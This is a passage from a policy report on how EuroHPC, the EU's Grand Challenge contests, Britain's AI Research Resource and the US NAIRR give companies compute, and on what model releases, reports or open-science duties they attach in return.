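| Selection | First come, first served | First come, first served | Panel of experts |
| Time to a decision | 2 working days | 4 working days | About 2 weeks after each cut-off date |

All three were still available in 2026, according to IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* and *AI Factories Access Calls* also give the 50,000-hour boundary.

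For its smallest awards, EuroHPC JU's staff check only that the applicant is eligible and the job is technically sound, with "no competitive selection process" (*Playground Access to AI factories*, 2025). This makes sense for 5,000 hours, because a full peer review could cost more than the computing.

The maximum Large Scale award is nearly five times what Cosine received in Britain. In 2024 the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, then one of the strongest open-weight models. The comparison is rough because the chips differ, but a single award could cover most of a serious training run.

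EuroHPC gives winning start-ups free computing time, help from the AI factory's staff and the right to keep their results. Standard US synchrotron contracts don't offer this combination.

### What these companies owe

According to EuroHPC JU, users of the AI factories generally commit to acknowledging EuroHPC in related publications, contributing to dissemination events, and submitting a report when the allocation ends. The documents for each call set out the details.

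The acknowledgement requirement has no effect if the company never publishes. A company might share something useful at an event, but it chooses what to present. The final report is the only one of the three that every company has to write, and EuroHPC supplies a template for it. EuroHPC doesn't commit in the Playground call to publishing the reports, so they may help its managers more than other developers.

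Academic users have the same three duties, with open science on top.

### How the 20% and 30% limits fit together

EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), a set of slides presented in June 2025, reserves up to 30% of EuroHPC's overall share of computing time for the free industrial track. At most another 25% goes to AI for science, which is open to companies only if they are taking part in EU-funded research.

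Companies that pay can use up to 20% of EuroHPC's time, and small companies that don't pay can use up to another 30%. Together they could take up half of that time, with no duty to publish for the small companies and probably none for the paying ones. Since EuroHPC controls at most half of a machine, this is at most a quarter of the whole machine.

The 20% cap applies to each supercomputer, and only the Council can change it. The 30% cap applies to EuroHPC's time as a whole, so free company use could exceed 30% on a popular machine. That cap is part of EuroHPC's access policy, which the Governing Board can revise.

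EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) puts the capacity of JUPITER, EuroHPC's largest machine, as equivalent to around 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If they ran all year, they would supply about 210 million GPU-hours. EuroHPC's half would be 105 million, and 30% of that is roughly 31 million, enough for 13 Large Scale awards of the maximum size or more than 6,000 Playground awards.

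### Keeping a model that the public paid to train

If a cloud provider charged €2 an hour for a similar chip, a Playground award would be worth €10,000, a full Fast Lane award €100,000 and the largest Large Scale award €4.8 million. The company owes the same three things whichever award it receives.

The terms seem about right for the two smaller awards. 50,000 GPU-hours is too little to train a competitive general-purpose model, and a duty to release weights would put off firms that are only testing an idea. An award worth €4.8 million, however, pays for an asset. Under Articles 17 and 18, the public gets no fee, no shares and no right to use the model, and the company need not repay anything if a foreign buyer takes it over, as AMD did with Silo AI.

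The public may well get its return through jobs, taxes and European suppliers, but EuroHPC would need to follow the companies for some years to find out. The case for the exemption also depends on the firms being unable to pay for compute, which the SME definition doesn't test. A start-up that has just raised €100 million can still qualify as an SME if its turnover is low enough.

EuroHPC could require more openness without a new law. Article 16 lets the Governing Board set specific conditions for particular types of user, and Article 17(6) makes access free for private innovation only "where appropriate". The Board could, for example, require Large Scale winners to publish their training logs or a detailed final report. Requiring them to publish the model weights would be harder to reconcile with the exemption.

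The size threshold also causes problems. A company with 240 staff can train a private model for free, while one with 260 has to pay the market price or follow open science. In 2026 the Council added start-ups and scale-ups to Article 16's list of intended users, but not to the articles on free time and open science. On a literal reading, a scale-up (a fast-growing young company) that has passed the SME limits may now use an ordinary EuroHPC supercomputer for private innovation but gets neither the free time nor the open-science exemption.

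### How much companies use

EuroHPC's pages for applicants list the ceilings but not the hours companies have used, so it is hard to tell whether the 30% limit matters in practice. If companies use only 5% of the hours, the argument about lost research time is mostly theoretical. LUMI's operators mention dozens of companies, but that doesn't show how many hours those companies used.

Figures on hours by type of user ought to exist, because each supercomputing centre must send the Governing Board an audit report and data on the use of access time by 31 January every year. The Board must monitor the EU's time by country and by type of user, including commercial use, and can shift time between categories. EuroHPC published its consolidated activity report for 2025 on 23 November 2026, and a yearly table of these hours would fit in such a report.

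The law also requires the Commission to evaluate EuroHPC. Evaluators advising the Commission found EuroHPC particularly effective in giving researchers, industry and the public sector access to its machines. That finding doesn't show whether small companies turned their free hours into products, or whether they would have bought the time anyway.

### Access to the AI gigafactories

The EU's next step is the AI gigafactory, a site for training and running very large models. Each needs computing power equal to at least 75,000 H100 chips, about three times JUPITER's. All delegations voted for the amendment to Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 on 16 January 2026 (Council of the EU, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173*, 2026), and it took effect on 20 January (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

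Private groups will build and run the gigafactories. Under Article 12b of the text that the Council of the EU adopted, the EU pays up to 17% of the investment in computing equipment, or buys access time of the same value in advance. The participating countries must at least match that, and the private group covers everything else, including running costs. The EU and the countries receive access time in proportion to their contributions. If the EU paid 17% and the countries together paid the same, they would control about a third of the time and the group could sell the rest.

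The EU's computing time is free for public bodies, for companies on EU-funded projects or with a Seal of Excellence, and for the "private innovation activities of SMEs and scale-ups". This is more generous than the rule for ordinary supercomputers because it explicitly includes scale-ups. The Council of the EU explains in the preamble that SMEs, start-ups and scale-ups need world-class machines for Europe to keep its lead in research and innovation.

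Article 12b has no open-science rule. EuroHPC's older rule, in Article 17(7), covers knowledge gained on "the supercomputers of the Joint Undertaking". In the current call, EuroHPC is buying time on machines that private groups will own, so the older rule probably doesn't apply. Research projects with Horizon Europe money would still have to follow that programme's publication rules. EuroHPC can also give free computing time to the winners of an EU-wide contest for open models, similar to the EU's two Grand Challenges, and those models must be widely available.

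The tender goes further towards secrecy, telling bidders that companies and public administrations need certainty that their "proprietary AI models remain under their exclusive control". This mainly reflects concern about foreign governments, and the tender requires operators to keep data in the EU and out of reach of other countries' laws. But a promise of exclusive control would be hard to reconcile with any later demand that users release their models.

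On 30 July 2026, EuroHPC opened the call described in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Bids were due by 12 November, and the Governing Board decisions that EuroHPC had listed by 23 November didn't include a choice of winners.

The EU hopes for over €10 billion of public money and another €20 billion from private investors for AI gigafactories, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion had been committed at the launch.

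Portugal's bid, for a site at Sines, shows how small the public share could be. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports up to €200 million of public money for computing time, which EuroHPC would match. The Commission expects each gigafactory to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Together, the two public contributions would therefore cover at most a tenth of the cost.

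Open Future describes this model as "public money as guaranteed demand". EuroHPC becomes a large customer that buys chip-hours and gives some of them away. It can still attach conditions to the hours it buys, because Article 12b leaves the detailed terms of the EU's time to the Governing Board. It has no similar power to set conditions for users of the hours that the private group sells.

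## The EU's prizes of compute for open models

EuroHPC's ordinary awards let a small company keep the model it trains. The European Commission has also run two contests for large blocks of EuroHPC time, and it expects the winning companies to release something publicly in return. In the Large AI Grand Challenge of 2024, winners could publish their findings instead of releasing the model, and only one winner has clearly released the kind of model the contest asked for. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge of 2026 requires an open model, which isn't due until 2027.

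AI-BOOST, an EU-funded project that organises AI competitions, ran both.

### The 2024 offer

Only small and medium-sized companies could enter the 2024 contest, and each had to apply alone, according to AI4Europe's *Large AI Grand Challenge*. The organisers offered up to four prizes, two with computing time on LUMI and two with time on Leonardo. Each prize was €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours, which the winner had to use within 12 months.

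Winners had to train a language model of at least 30 billion parameters from scratch rather than adapt an existing one. According to EuroCC, a European network of supercomputing support centres, they also had to follow the best available scaling laws, which are formulas for matching a model's size to its data and computing time.

In return, the Commission expected each winner either to release its model under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or to publish its research findings. LUMI's operators describe this as an expectation, while CORDIS, the EU's research news service, says in *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* that the teams "will have to" do it. Neither source mentions a penalty for failing to do so.

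The licence wording is odd because it describes a licence as both open-source and non-commercial, and open-source licences normally allow commercial use. A non-commercial licence lets researchers study a model but makes other businesses negotiate to use it. A winner could therefore release its model and still keep it from the companies best placed to build on it. Celera's similar terms held back later research on the genes it sequenced.

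### Four winners and a runner-up

In June 2024 the Commission gave the four prizes to Tilde (Latvia), Lingua Custodia (France), Unbabel (Portugal) and Textgain (Belgium), out of 94 proposals. Tilde and Unbabel work on translation, Lingua Custodia on language software for finance, and Textgain on detecting hate speech.

The Commission's competition had four winners. EuroHPC gave a smaller award, 800,000 GPU-hours on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, to the Spanish company Multiverse Computing, which ranked fifth. Some accounts count Multiverse as a fifth winner, but Portugal Global, Portugal's trade agency, says these hours came on top of the competition, and The Next Web (2024) also calls them additional.

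Multiverse's press release, reprinted in The Quantum Insider's *EU-Funded AI-Boost Project Selects Multiverse Computing* (2024), said the company had won "funding and time on a supercomputer". CORDIS also mentions funding but quotes the same release, so it may not be independent evidence. The four winners shared the entire €1 million prize budget, so any money for Multiverse must have come from somewhere else. CORDIS does list Multiverse among the teams required to deliver a model or a publication.

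### What the companies released

| Company | Award | Release | Date | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilde | €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours | TildeOpen, 30 billion parameters, with a paper on how Tilde made it | September 2025 | CC-BY-4.0, which allows commercial use |
| Lingua Custodia, now Dragon LLM | €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours | Dragon, a new model design, at 3.6 billion parameters | Not established | Not established |
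| Unbabel | €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Textgain | €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Multiverse Computing (runner-up) | 800,000 GPU-hours | HyperNova 60B 2602, a compressed OpenAI model rather than one trained from scratch | February 2026 | Not established |

Tilde shared much more than the prize required. Anyone can download TildeOpen, change it and sell the result, as long as they credit Tilde. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) also explains how the model was made. The team trained it on 768 of LUMI's AMD chips for about 1.5 million GPU-hours, three quarters of the prize. The paper lists the data sources and filters, and reports that the team slowed training down because the model's error kept spiking. Another team training on LUMI could use these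 details, which companies usually leave in their private logs.

A company could meet a release condition with a model too poor to be useful, so quality matters too. Bergmanis and colleagues compared TildeOpen with three open multilingual models of similar size. It came first on grammar and reading comprehension. On a general knowledge test it scored 59.9%, well below the 69.3% of Gemma 2, an older Google model. But in the smaller languages it made up to ten times fewer language errors than Gemma 2. That seems a reasonable return for the public, since large American companies have little reason to improve their models in languages such as Latvian.

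Tilde could also afford to give away the general TildeOpen model because it sells translation and other language services. LUMI's operators quote its chief executive saying that the company will keep tuning the model for business uses, and it can charge for those versions. Giving away a model would be harder for Cosine, which sells the model itself.

Dragon LLM's result is harder to judge. The European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers* credits the company with a design that matches the quality of leading models with a third of the computing power. But the first Dragon model is about an eighth of the contest's minimum size, and the Commission describes larger ones as "forthcoming".

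Multiverse's HyperNova is free to download, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Multiverse Computing Launches Quantum Inspired HyperNova 60B 2602*. It's a version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B that Multiverse shrank to about half the memory. The smaller model may well be useful, but Multiverse won its compute hours to train a new model from scratch, and it is unclear whether it ever released that model.

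It is also unclear what Unbabel and Textgain delivered. Unbabel has shared models before, and Tilde used one of them to filter its translation data.

### The trouble with "or publish"

There is too little evidence to call the 2024 contest a failure, since the companies whose results are unclear may have complied. Compliance is hard to check because winners could publish research findings instead of releasing a model. If every winner had to release a model of at least 30 billion parameters, anyone could check by looking for the file. "Research findings" could mean a full technical paper or a few pages about a new design, and a company that kept its weights private could still have done everything it promised.

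Publishing a paper is also much less useful to other developers than releasing the model. They can learn from the paper, but they would need a similar amount of computing time to reproduce the model, which the company keeps and can sell.

There are two decent arguments for letting winners publish findings instead of releasing a model. The first is that some companies might not have entered without that option, but with 94 proposals for four prizes, the Commission could have lost most of its applicants and still had a contest. The second is that training runs sometimes fail, and a company with no usable model can still publish what went wrong. That is a good reason to require findings from every winner, and to excuse a winner from releasing a model only if it doesn't have one. Tilde provided both a model and findings.

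The timing was also a problem, because the winners received their award for a proposal, before they had a model. The organisers could have withheld the €250,000 until the model was released, which would have given them at least some leverage over a company that lost interest.

### What 2 million GPU-hours are worth

The cash was by far the smaller part of the prize. It came to 12.5 cents per GPU-hour, so the computing was worth more than the cash if an hour would have cost more than that elsewhere.

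Cosine's award gives a rough 2026 price of at least £4 an hour, which would make 2 million hours worth £8 million or more. But Cosine's hours are on newer and much faster chips. LUMI's chips date from 2021 and Leonardo's from 2020, so an hour on either gets less done. If I mark the price down by three quarters to allow for that, the sum is:

2,000,000 hours × £4 × 0.25 = £2 million

That's over €2 million, or at least eight times the cash. The discount is a guess, but only a much steeper discount would change the conclusion. On the same basis, Multiverse's 800,000 hours were worth about £800,000, and probably more because MareNostrum 5 has newer chips.

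This amount is what a company would save if it needed all the hours and would otherwise have rented them, not what the hours cost the public. The hours are also worth less to a company that must first adapt its software to LUMI's AMD chips, a step that Silo AI found very expensive.

The winners still had costs. Tilde's paper has eight authors, and €250,000 wouldn't pay eight people for long. So Tilde has some claim to a commercial advantage from the model, though a much weaker one than if it had also paid for the computing.

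The 2024 terms now look strict because EuroHPC's Large Scale awards can be bigger than these prizes and let a small company keep its model private. A company that wants to sell its model therefore has little reason to enter a contest that makes it give the model away, unless the contest offers much more compute or prestige.

### The 2026 contest

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge offers more, giving its single winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total capacity for a year, along with help from the AI factories. The Commission launched it on 13 February 2026, and applications closed on 13 April.

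The size limit on companies is gone. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), from the Italian centre that runs Leonardo, sets out the conditions:

- The model must have at least 400 billion parameters.
- It must have a modular design, such as a mixture of experts, in which only some parts of the model work on each piece of text. This saves computing.
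- A company must lead the project, though universities can join.
- The companies must be established in the EU and under EU control.
- Applicants must already have developed models with more than 100 billion parameters.

The last two conditions probably left few candidates. Silo AI, for example, would fail the control test because AMD owns it.

On 19 June the European Commission announced that the EUROPA consortium had won (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Domyn, the Italian company that trained Domyn Small on Leonardo, leads the consortium. It had already built models with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*.

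The size of the award depends on what counts as EuroHPC's capacity. On JUPITER alone, 2.5% of the year's roughly 210 million GPU-hours is about 5 million. Including EuroHPC's other machines would raise the figure, while counting only EuroHPC's share of each machine would lower it. At €2 to €4 an hour, 5 million hours would be worth €10 million to €20 million. DeepSeek-V3's final training run used just over half that many hours, though EUROPA will need many of its hours for experiments and failed attempts.

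The prize should provide enough compute to train a good open model. The European Commission wants one that outperforms the state of the art on a range of tasks, which seems unlikely with this much compute, because DeepSeek-V3 dates from 2024 and the leading companies now use far more.

### What EUROPA has to release

Cineca describes the release condition as alignment with open science, "including open weights and architecture", so the winner can't meet it by publishing only a paper. *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, by DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, also lists a commitment to broad community access.

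The public announcements don't specify a licence, a release deadline or a penalty, and refer applicants to a separate guide. The 2024 contest used non-commercial wording. The Commission expects businesses, as well as researchers and public authorities, to use the model, and a non-commercial licence would largely prevent business use.

In June Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, said the company's model would be "fully open-source and reproducible" and that companies and governments could run it on their own machines at no cost, according to a report carried by Euronext. Outsiders would need the training data and code as well as the weights to reproduce it, and the announcements don't require the release of the data or the code. In its own press release, Domyn (2026) promised an open-source model but didn't mention reproducibility.

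EuroHPC could make sure the weights are released without relying on Domyn. Domyn will train the model on EuroHPC's machines, so the finished weights will be stored there, at least for a while. The contract could let EuroHPC publish them on a set date, much as ESRF opens X-ray data after three years. That would be a drastic condition for an ordinary company user, but the EUROPA consortium has already agreed to an open model.

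Open weights also deal with the problem of foreign takeovers. If an American company bought Domyn after the release, Europeans would still have the model.

### Progress and the question of need

The model is still in development. *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report of 30 October, gives its planned size as about 500 billion parameters and its release date as 2027. In the Euronext report, Sharka also promised a launch within a year of June 2026. Two institutes of Fraunhofer, the German applied research organisation, are partners.

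Domyn's previous project suggests that EUROPA's model could arrive late. EuroHPC gave the company six months on Leonardo from July 2025 to build a small open-source model, according to EuroHPC JU's *Domyn Edge*. Domyn released the 4-billion-parameter model on 20 October 2026, roughly nine months after the allocation ended. If EUROPA's model also took nine months after its year of computing, it would arrive in 2028.

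Domyn is also much richer than the 2024 winners. Two months after the award, it raised about $1.1 billion, roughly 90% of it debt, to expand a supercomputer it had built with Nvidia in southern Italy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*). The EuroHPC hours are worth perhaps 1 or 2% of that sum. Domyn might have trained a large model without them, and if it had been free to keep the model to itself, the award would look like a gift to a company that didn't need one. The release condition makes this less worrying, because the public gets the model whether or not Domyn could have paid for the computing. The hours would be wasted mainly if Domyn would have published the same model anyway.

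## National AI research resources in Britain and the United States

Britain gives companies free computing time on its public AI supercomputers and caps the share of each project that this time may cover. It puts little emphasis on publishing the results. The American counterpart mostly does the reverse, with companies donating computing power, software and AI models to university researchers.

The British programme is the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which supplied Cosine's 500,000 GPU-hours. It started with Isambard-AI in Bristol and a smaller machine in Cambridge called Dawn. In October 2026, a new machine called Zenith replaced Dawn among those open to applicants. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a government research funder, launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024.

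### Britain's routes for companies

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder, runs most of the routes into AIRR with the business department. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes the smallest award, the Gateway, which is for newcomers and for teams testing their code before they apply for more compute. The Rapid Access route is for smaller firms developing AI products "prior to market launch", and the Innovator route took larger projects until January 2026. Two more calls followed in the summer, the *AI open access call* for scientific work and the *Cloud access call*, which paid for time on commercial clouds. Sovereign AI, the state investment fund that picked Cosine, chooses start-ups separately.

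| Route | Most a project can get | Companies that could apply | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 10,000 GPU-hours in 3 months | Any size | UKRI and department staff, with a partial lottery |
| Rapid Access | 20,000 GPU-hours in 3 months | Small and medium-sized | UKRI and department staff |
| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours in 6 months | Any size | Two expert reviewers, then a partial lottery |
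| AI open access call | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours in 6 or 12 months | Probably only small and medium-sized | Other applicants, then a partial lottery |
| Cloud access call | £400,000 of cloud credits | Small and medium-sized | Government evaluators, with a ballot if too many apply |
| Sovereign AI | 1 million GPU-hours | Start-ups | The fund |

A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes AIRR as free for scientists, public bodies, start-ups and SMEs. Large companies can also get access, since UKRI's Gateway guidance allowed UK businesses "of any size". *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* states that all projects must take place in Britain and aim to benefit the country.

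One of the three Gateway criteria comes close to covering openness. Applicants must describe their outputs and how these will benefit their own team and "contribute to wider research or innovation activities". A company could meet this criterion by developing a better product. Staff then sort the applications into three tiers and draw lots if necessary, giving priority to people who haven't used AIRR before.

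The open access call had a budget of 8 million GPU-hours, so it could have funded as few as six projects or as many as 160. Applicants reviewed up to five of each other's proposals, and anyone who missed the review deadline was disqualified. UKRI grouped the reviewers so that nobody could improve their own ranking by marking down another applicant. This method finds reviewers cheaply, but companies have to show their plans to other applicants. INCITE, by contrast, requires reviewers of confidential material to sign nondisclosure agreements.

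The cloud call was open for a week in July 2026 and aimed to fund about 20 projects, so it cost at most about £8 million. Davies and Vipra warned that this type of voucher scheme can end up subsidising the big cloud providers. The call did address the worry that companies would have done the work anyway, since one of its four criteria was "additionality", meaning what difference the free compute would make. But additionality would count least when credits were scarcest, because if too many firms applied, officials would shortlist them on national benefit and deliverability alone and then hold a ballot.

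### How subsidy law shapes the conditions

Free computing is a subsidy to a company that would otherwise have to pay for it. The Subsidy Control Act 2022 is there to stop public bodies from giving some firms an unfair advantage over others, and it applies to every route into AIRR. UKRI applies it by asking how close the work is to the market:

- **Fundamental research** seeks new knowledge with no particular product in mind. Only research organisations can get AIRR time for it.
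- **A feasibility study** checks whether an idea is worth pursuing.
- **Industrial research** seeks new knowledge that the company means to use in a product.
- **Experimental development** uses existing knowledge to build or improve a product, for example by making a prototype.

A business has to state the full eligible cost of its project, including staff training and software development. The free compute can make up only a certain percentage of that cost, and the company must fund the rest.

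| Company | Feasibility study or industrial research | Experimental development |
|---|---|---|
| Micro or small | 70% | 45% |
| Medium-sized | 60% | 35% |
| Large | 50% | 25% |

If the compute is worth *A* and the ceiling is *r*, the project must cost at least *A*/*r*, and the company must contribute at least *A*(1/*r* − 1). The largest Innovator award, 150,000 GPU-hours, is worth £600,000 at the £4 an hour that Cosine's award implies. To receive it, a small company must contribute about £257,000 of its own for industrial research, or about £733,000 for experimental development. A large company must contribute £1.8 million for experimental development.

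The company spends the money on its own project rather than paying it to UKRI, so the rule works as a test of commitment, and the public gets nothing back directly.

This classification is hard to apply to AI. A start-up that trains a model with a new design could fairly call the work industrial research, but if it plans to sell the model next year, the same training run looks like experimental development. In the example above, being classed as industrial research is worth about £476,000 to a small company, so every applicant has a reason to describe its product as research.

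The ceilings also make the largest awards unaffordable for many small firms. The 1.4 million hours offered in the open access call would be worth £5.6 million at the same price, and a small company using them for experimental development would need to put in £6.8 million of its own money. By comparison, Cosine had raised $8 million in total.

The ceiling is the same whether a company publishes all of its results or none. EU state aid law uses the same basic percentages, but it lets governments pay up to 15 percentage points more if the company spreads its results widely, for example through open-access publications or free software. UKRI's guidance for AIRR offers no such bonus. Because the Act sets out general principles and leaves the percentages to funders, UKRI could probably add one without new legislation. This would give companies a mild incentive to share their results.

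### What the Isambard terms require

Users of Isambard-AI must accept the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*. The university's *Schedule 1*, an extract from the grant agreement for the machine, adds to these terms. Read literally, the two documents would exclude Cosine.

The university acquires no intellectual property rights in a user's "Material", which covers whatever the user uploads and whatever the user computes from it, including a trained model's weights. Under the grant extract, new rights belong to the party that generates them, unless the parties agree otherwise. The university may, however, use any suggestion a user makes for improving the machine.

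The protection for secrets is weaker. The university promises to look after the personal data it holds, but the main terms contain no similar promise about a company's results. The university may share details of a project or its files with UKRI, and users must answer reasonable questions about their files so that it can check they are keeping to the terms. Users are responsible for most of their own security. For instance, they must set up the necessary controls themselves to run sensitive government work on the machine.

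The strictest clauses for users of Isambard-AI are those on publication. Users must "disseminate the useful results" of all their research to the public, and the research must not be for "private or commercial consumption or gain". A separate subsidy control clause requires that "all results must be freely made available for wider societal benefit". The next clause bans all commercial use.

On paper, that is a far broader release condition than any at the American supercomputers. However, it has no deadline, and the terms don't specify whether "all results" includes a model's weights, which a university group might well want to keep private for a while. The university can suspend or close an account for breaking the terms, and can sue for any loss it suffers, including damage to its reputation.

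Users have few reporting duties, but they must cooperate when the university has to pass information to UKRI or the government. The university itself may have to report on outputs and outcomes for seven years after its grant ends. UKRI also refuses to consider a new application from a grant holder whose final report is overdue. That would be a useful rule for companies as well, because a start-up that wanted more hours would first have to report how it used its last allocation.

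The most likely reason Cosine can train a commercial model on Isambard-AI is that the public terms are older than the company access routes. The terms refer to a government AI taskforce by a name it stopped using in 2023, and the attached access principles list safety research, universities, non-profits and public bodies, and are based on "no commercial use". Successful applicants now receive separate award terms with UKRI's offer letter and accept them by logging in. These presumably override the older terms for companies, but UKRI doesn't appear to publish them, so outsiders can't tell whether a company using Isambard-AI must share any results with the public.

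Another part of UKRI shows that a clear contract for companies is possible. STFC (2026), the research council that runs the Hartree Centre, a computing centre that works with industry, publishes the award terms for one of the centre's other industry schemes. The company owns its results, and each side keeps the other's confidential information secret for five years. The company must contribute staff time worth at least 20% of the council's costs. It must also report outputs and impacts to the council, including commercially sensitive information, during the project and for some years afterwards. The council keeps the sensitive information confidential, so the public learns little under this contract.

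### The start-ups that the government picks

Sovereign AI's first call for AIRR time, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), was open only to researchers at universities and public research bodies. Less than a year later the fund was giving time to start-ups, and it named six in April 2026. They include Prima Mente, which builds AI models of the biology behind brain diseases, and Twig Bio, which designs microbes for manufacturing. Another is Odyssey, which is developing models that learn from sights and sounds as well as words and has operations in California alongside its British team, according to the UK government.

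Sovereign AI requires applicants to do substantive AI research and development in the UK. Recipients go through due diligence, and the fund expects them to comply with all applicable laws, "including UK copyright law". The copyright condition touches on training data, although recipients would have to follow that law anyway. The published offer doesn't list the percentage ceilings that UKRI uses.

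Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the fund received more than 200 applications in three months, requesting over 67 million GPU-hours. That is about 17 months of the entire Isambard-AI machine, whose 5,448 chips could supply about 48 million hours if they all ran for a full year. In response, the fund doubled the compute available to start-ups, and it has since closed the round.

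London Economics, a consultancy, evaluated AIRR's first phase for the government and found that capacity had been sufficient. But *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) quotes the consultancy's warning that, with Sovereign AI's allocations and others on the way, demand already appears "constrained by system capacity". The concern that companies take hours from open research was mostly theoretical when AIRR had room for everyone, but it is becoming a real one for academics.

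The same queue gives the government bargaining power. If 200 firms want the hours, it could insist on some public return and still fill the machine. The government has shown interest in openness elsewhere. *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* (Saran, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced funding for computer access for open-source developers. But that funding is separate and supports people who already publish their work.

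### NAIRR, where companies are the donors

NAIRR pools computing, data, software and AI models from government and private contributors, and allocates them to researchers and teachers. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counts 13 partner agencies and 28 private-sector contributors. The list in OpenMined's *Two Years In*, by a non-profit that makes privacy software and is itself a partner, includes:

- chipmakers such as Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Cerebras;
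- cloud providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft;
- developers of AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta;
- non-profits such as the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI.

The pilot took applications from US-based researchers and educators at universities, non-profits and public bodies. Small businesses could apply only if they had a federal grant, meaning an agency had already judged their work worth funding. Large companies could contribute resources but not receive them. The main strand, NAIRR Open, is for open research, which the team will normally publish. A second strand, NAIRR Secure, is for work with sensitive material such as medical records.

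So the question of whether a company can keep a model it trained at public expense barely arises in the NAIRR pilot, but it may arise soon. The US government's entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR)* (2026), says the next phase will create "practical pathways for researchers, startups and small businesses". If those pathways do not require a federal grant, NAIRR will have to decide whether start-ups must still do open research, as Britain has had to decide with AIRR.

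The next phase depends on a permanent operations centre. In September 2025 NSF invited bids to run it, offering $35 million. According to OpenMined, the centre will coordinate the programme day to day, build its application portal and bring in partners, all of which the pilot has handled through temporary arrangements. The OECD entry, last updated in May 2026, still described the centre as a funding opportunity and named no winner.

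The $35 million seems to be for running the organisation rather than buying chips. The task force that designed NAIRR estimated in January 2023 that the full resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years, about 75 times as much. Unless Congress provides something closer to that amount, the permanent NAIRR will keep relying on what agencies and companies choose to contribute. The CREATE AI Act, a bill to write NAIRR into law, would let it accept private donations. OpenMined attributes that new clause to "the current fiscal environment".

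### Do the donors have too much influence?

Two American research organisations, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, objected to this kind of arrangement in 2021, before the pilot existed. In a joint submission to the government, they argued that a national resource built on large technology companies' infrastructure would strengthen those companies instead of making researchers independent of them.

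A student who learns on free credits from one cloud provider writes code for that provider's tools and will probably keep paying for them when the credits run out. A group that studies an AI model through its owner's service sees only what the owner allows. Companies can also stop donating credits or access. A company that donates a million dollars of credits may give up much less than that if its chips would otherwise sit idle, and it gains future customers and goodwill.

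Donors can also have a say in who gets their resources. OpenMined reports that it reviewed proposals from researchers who wanted to work with it, and that "not every proposal was a fit". It adds that in the first year some proposals were turned down "without clear recourse" and partners had little chance to talk to applicants before decisions. OpenMined gives away privacy software and expertise, so its interest in a good match raises little concern. A company that sells AI models would be more troubling in the same role, because it could see rivals' ideas early and reject research that might embarrass it. OpenMined's account doesn't show that any company has done this.

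The main reply is that many of these researchers had no alternative. NSF says that for many teams the research would otherwise have been difficult or impossible, and argues that the partnership goes beyond what any single company or agency could achieve. NAIRR has 28 contributors, several of them direct rivals, so a researcher turned away by one can often try another. It also includes publicly funded machines. The programme has supported research that AI companies might not welcome. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, for example, used NAIRR computing to show that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code.

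That example is good evidence against the fear of censorship, though weaker than it looks, because NSF doesn't identify whose computers the team used. The team may have used a public cluster, whose operator has no product to protect. The worry about dependence is harder to answer, because it applies even if every donor behaves well. NSF could address much of it by publishing what each donor gives, how many proposals each one declines and why. It could also require donors to hand over a block of credits in advance and let NSF and its reviewers choose the projects.

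Unlike Britain's model, the American one at least avoids giving public assets to companies, but it lets private firms help determine which tools public researchers learn to use. Nvidia has some of this influence in Britain too, because Isambard-AI runs on its chips, but the British government bought those chips and decides who uses them.

### Projects, companies and outputs

NAIRR had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students by early 2026. AIRR's first phase had 414 projects from 43 British universities. The two totals are hard to compare because a NAIRR project might be anything from a year on a supercomputer to some free credits.

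Companies' share of either is hard to determine. The 414 British projects are all from universities, and Salmon's account of the evaluation gives no figure for companies. The six start-ups named in April could together have received at most 6 million GPU-hours, about an eighth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* puts start-ups' access at around £20 million a year, which at £4 an hour would be 5 million GPU-hours, or about a tenth of that supply. If that figure predates the doubling in June, the share could now be nearer a fifth. Access through UKRI's rounds would add to this.

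NSF gives no count of companies. The five projects highlighted in its two-year review all come from universities or university-led institutes, as one would expect from the eligibility rules.

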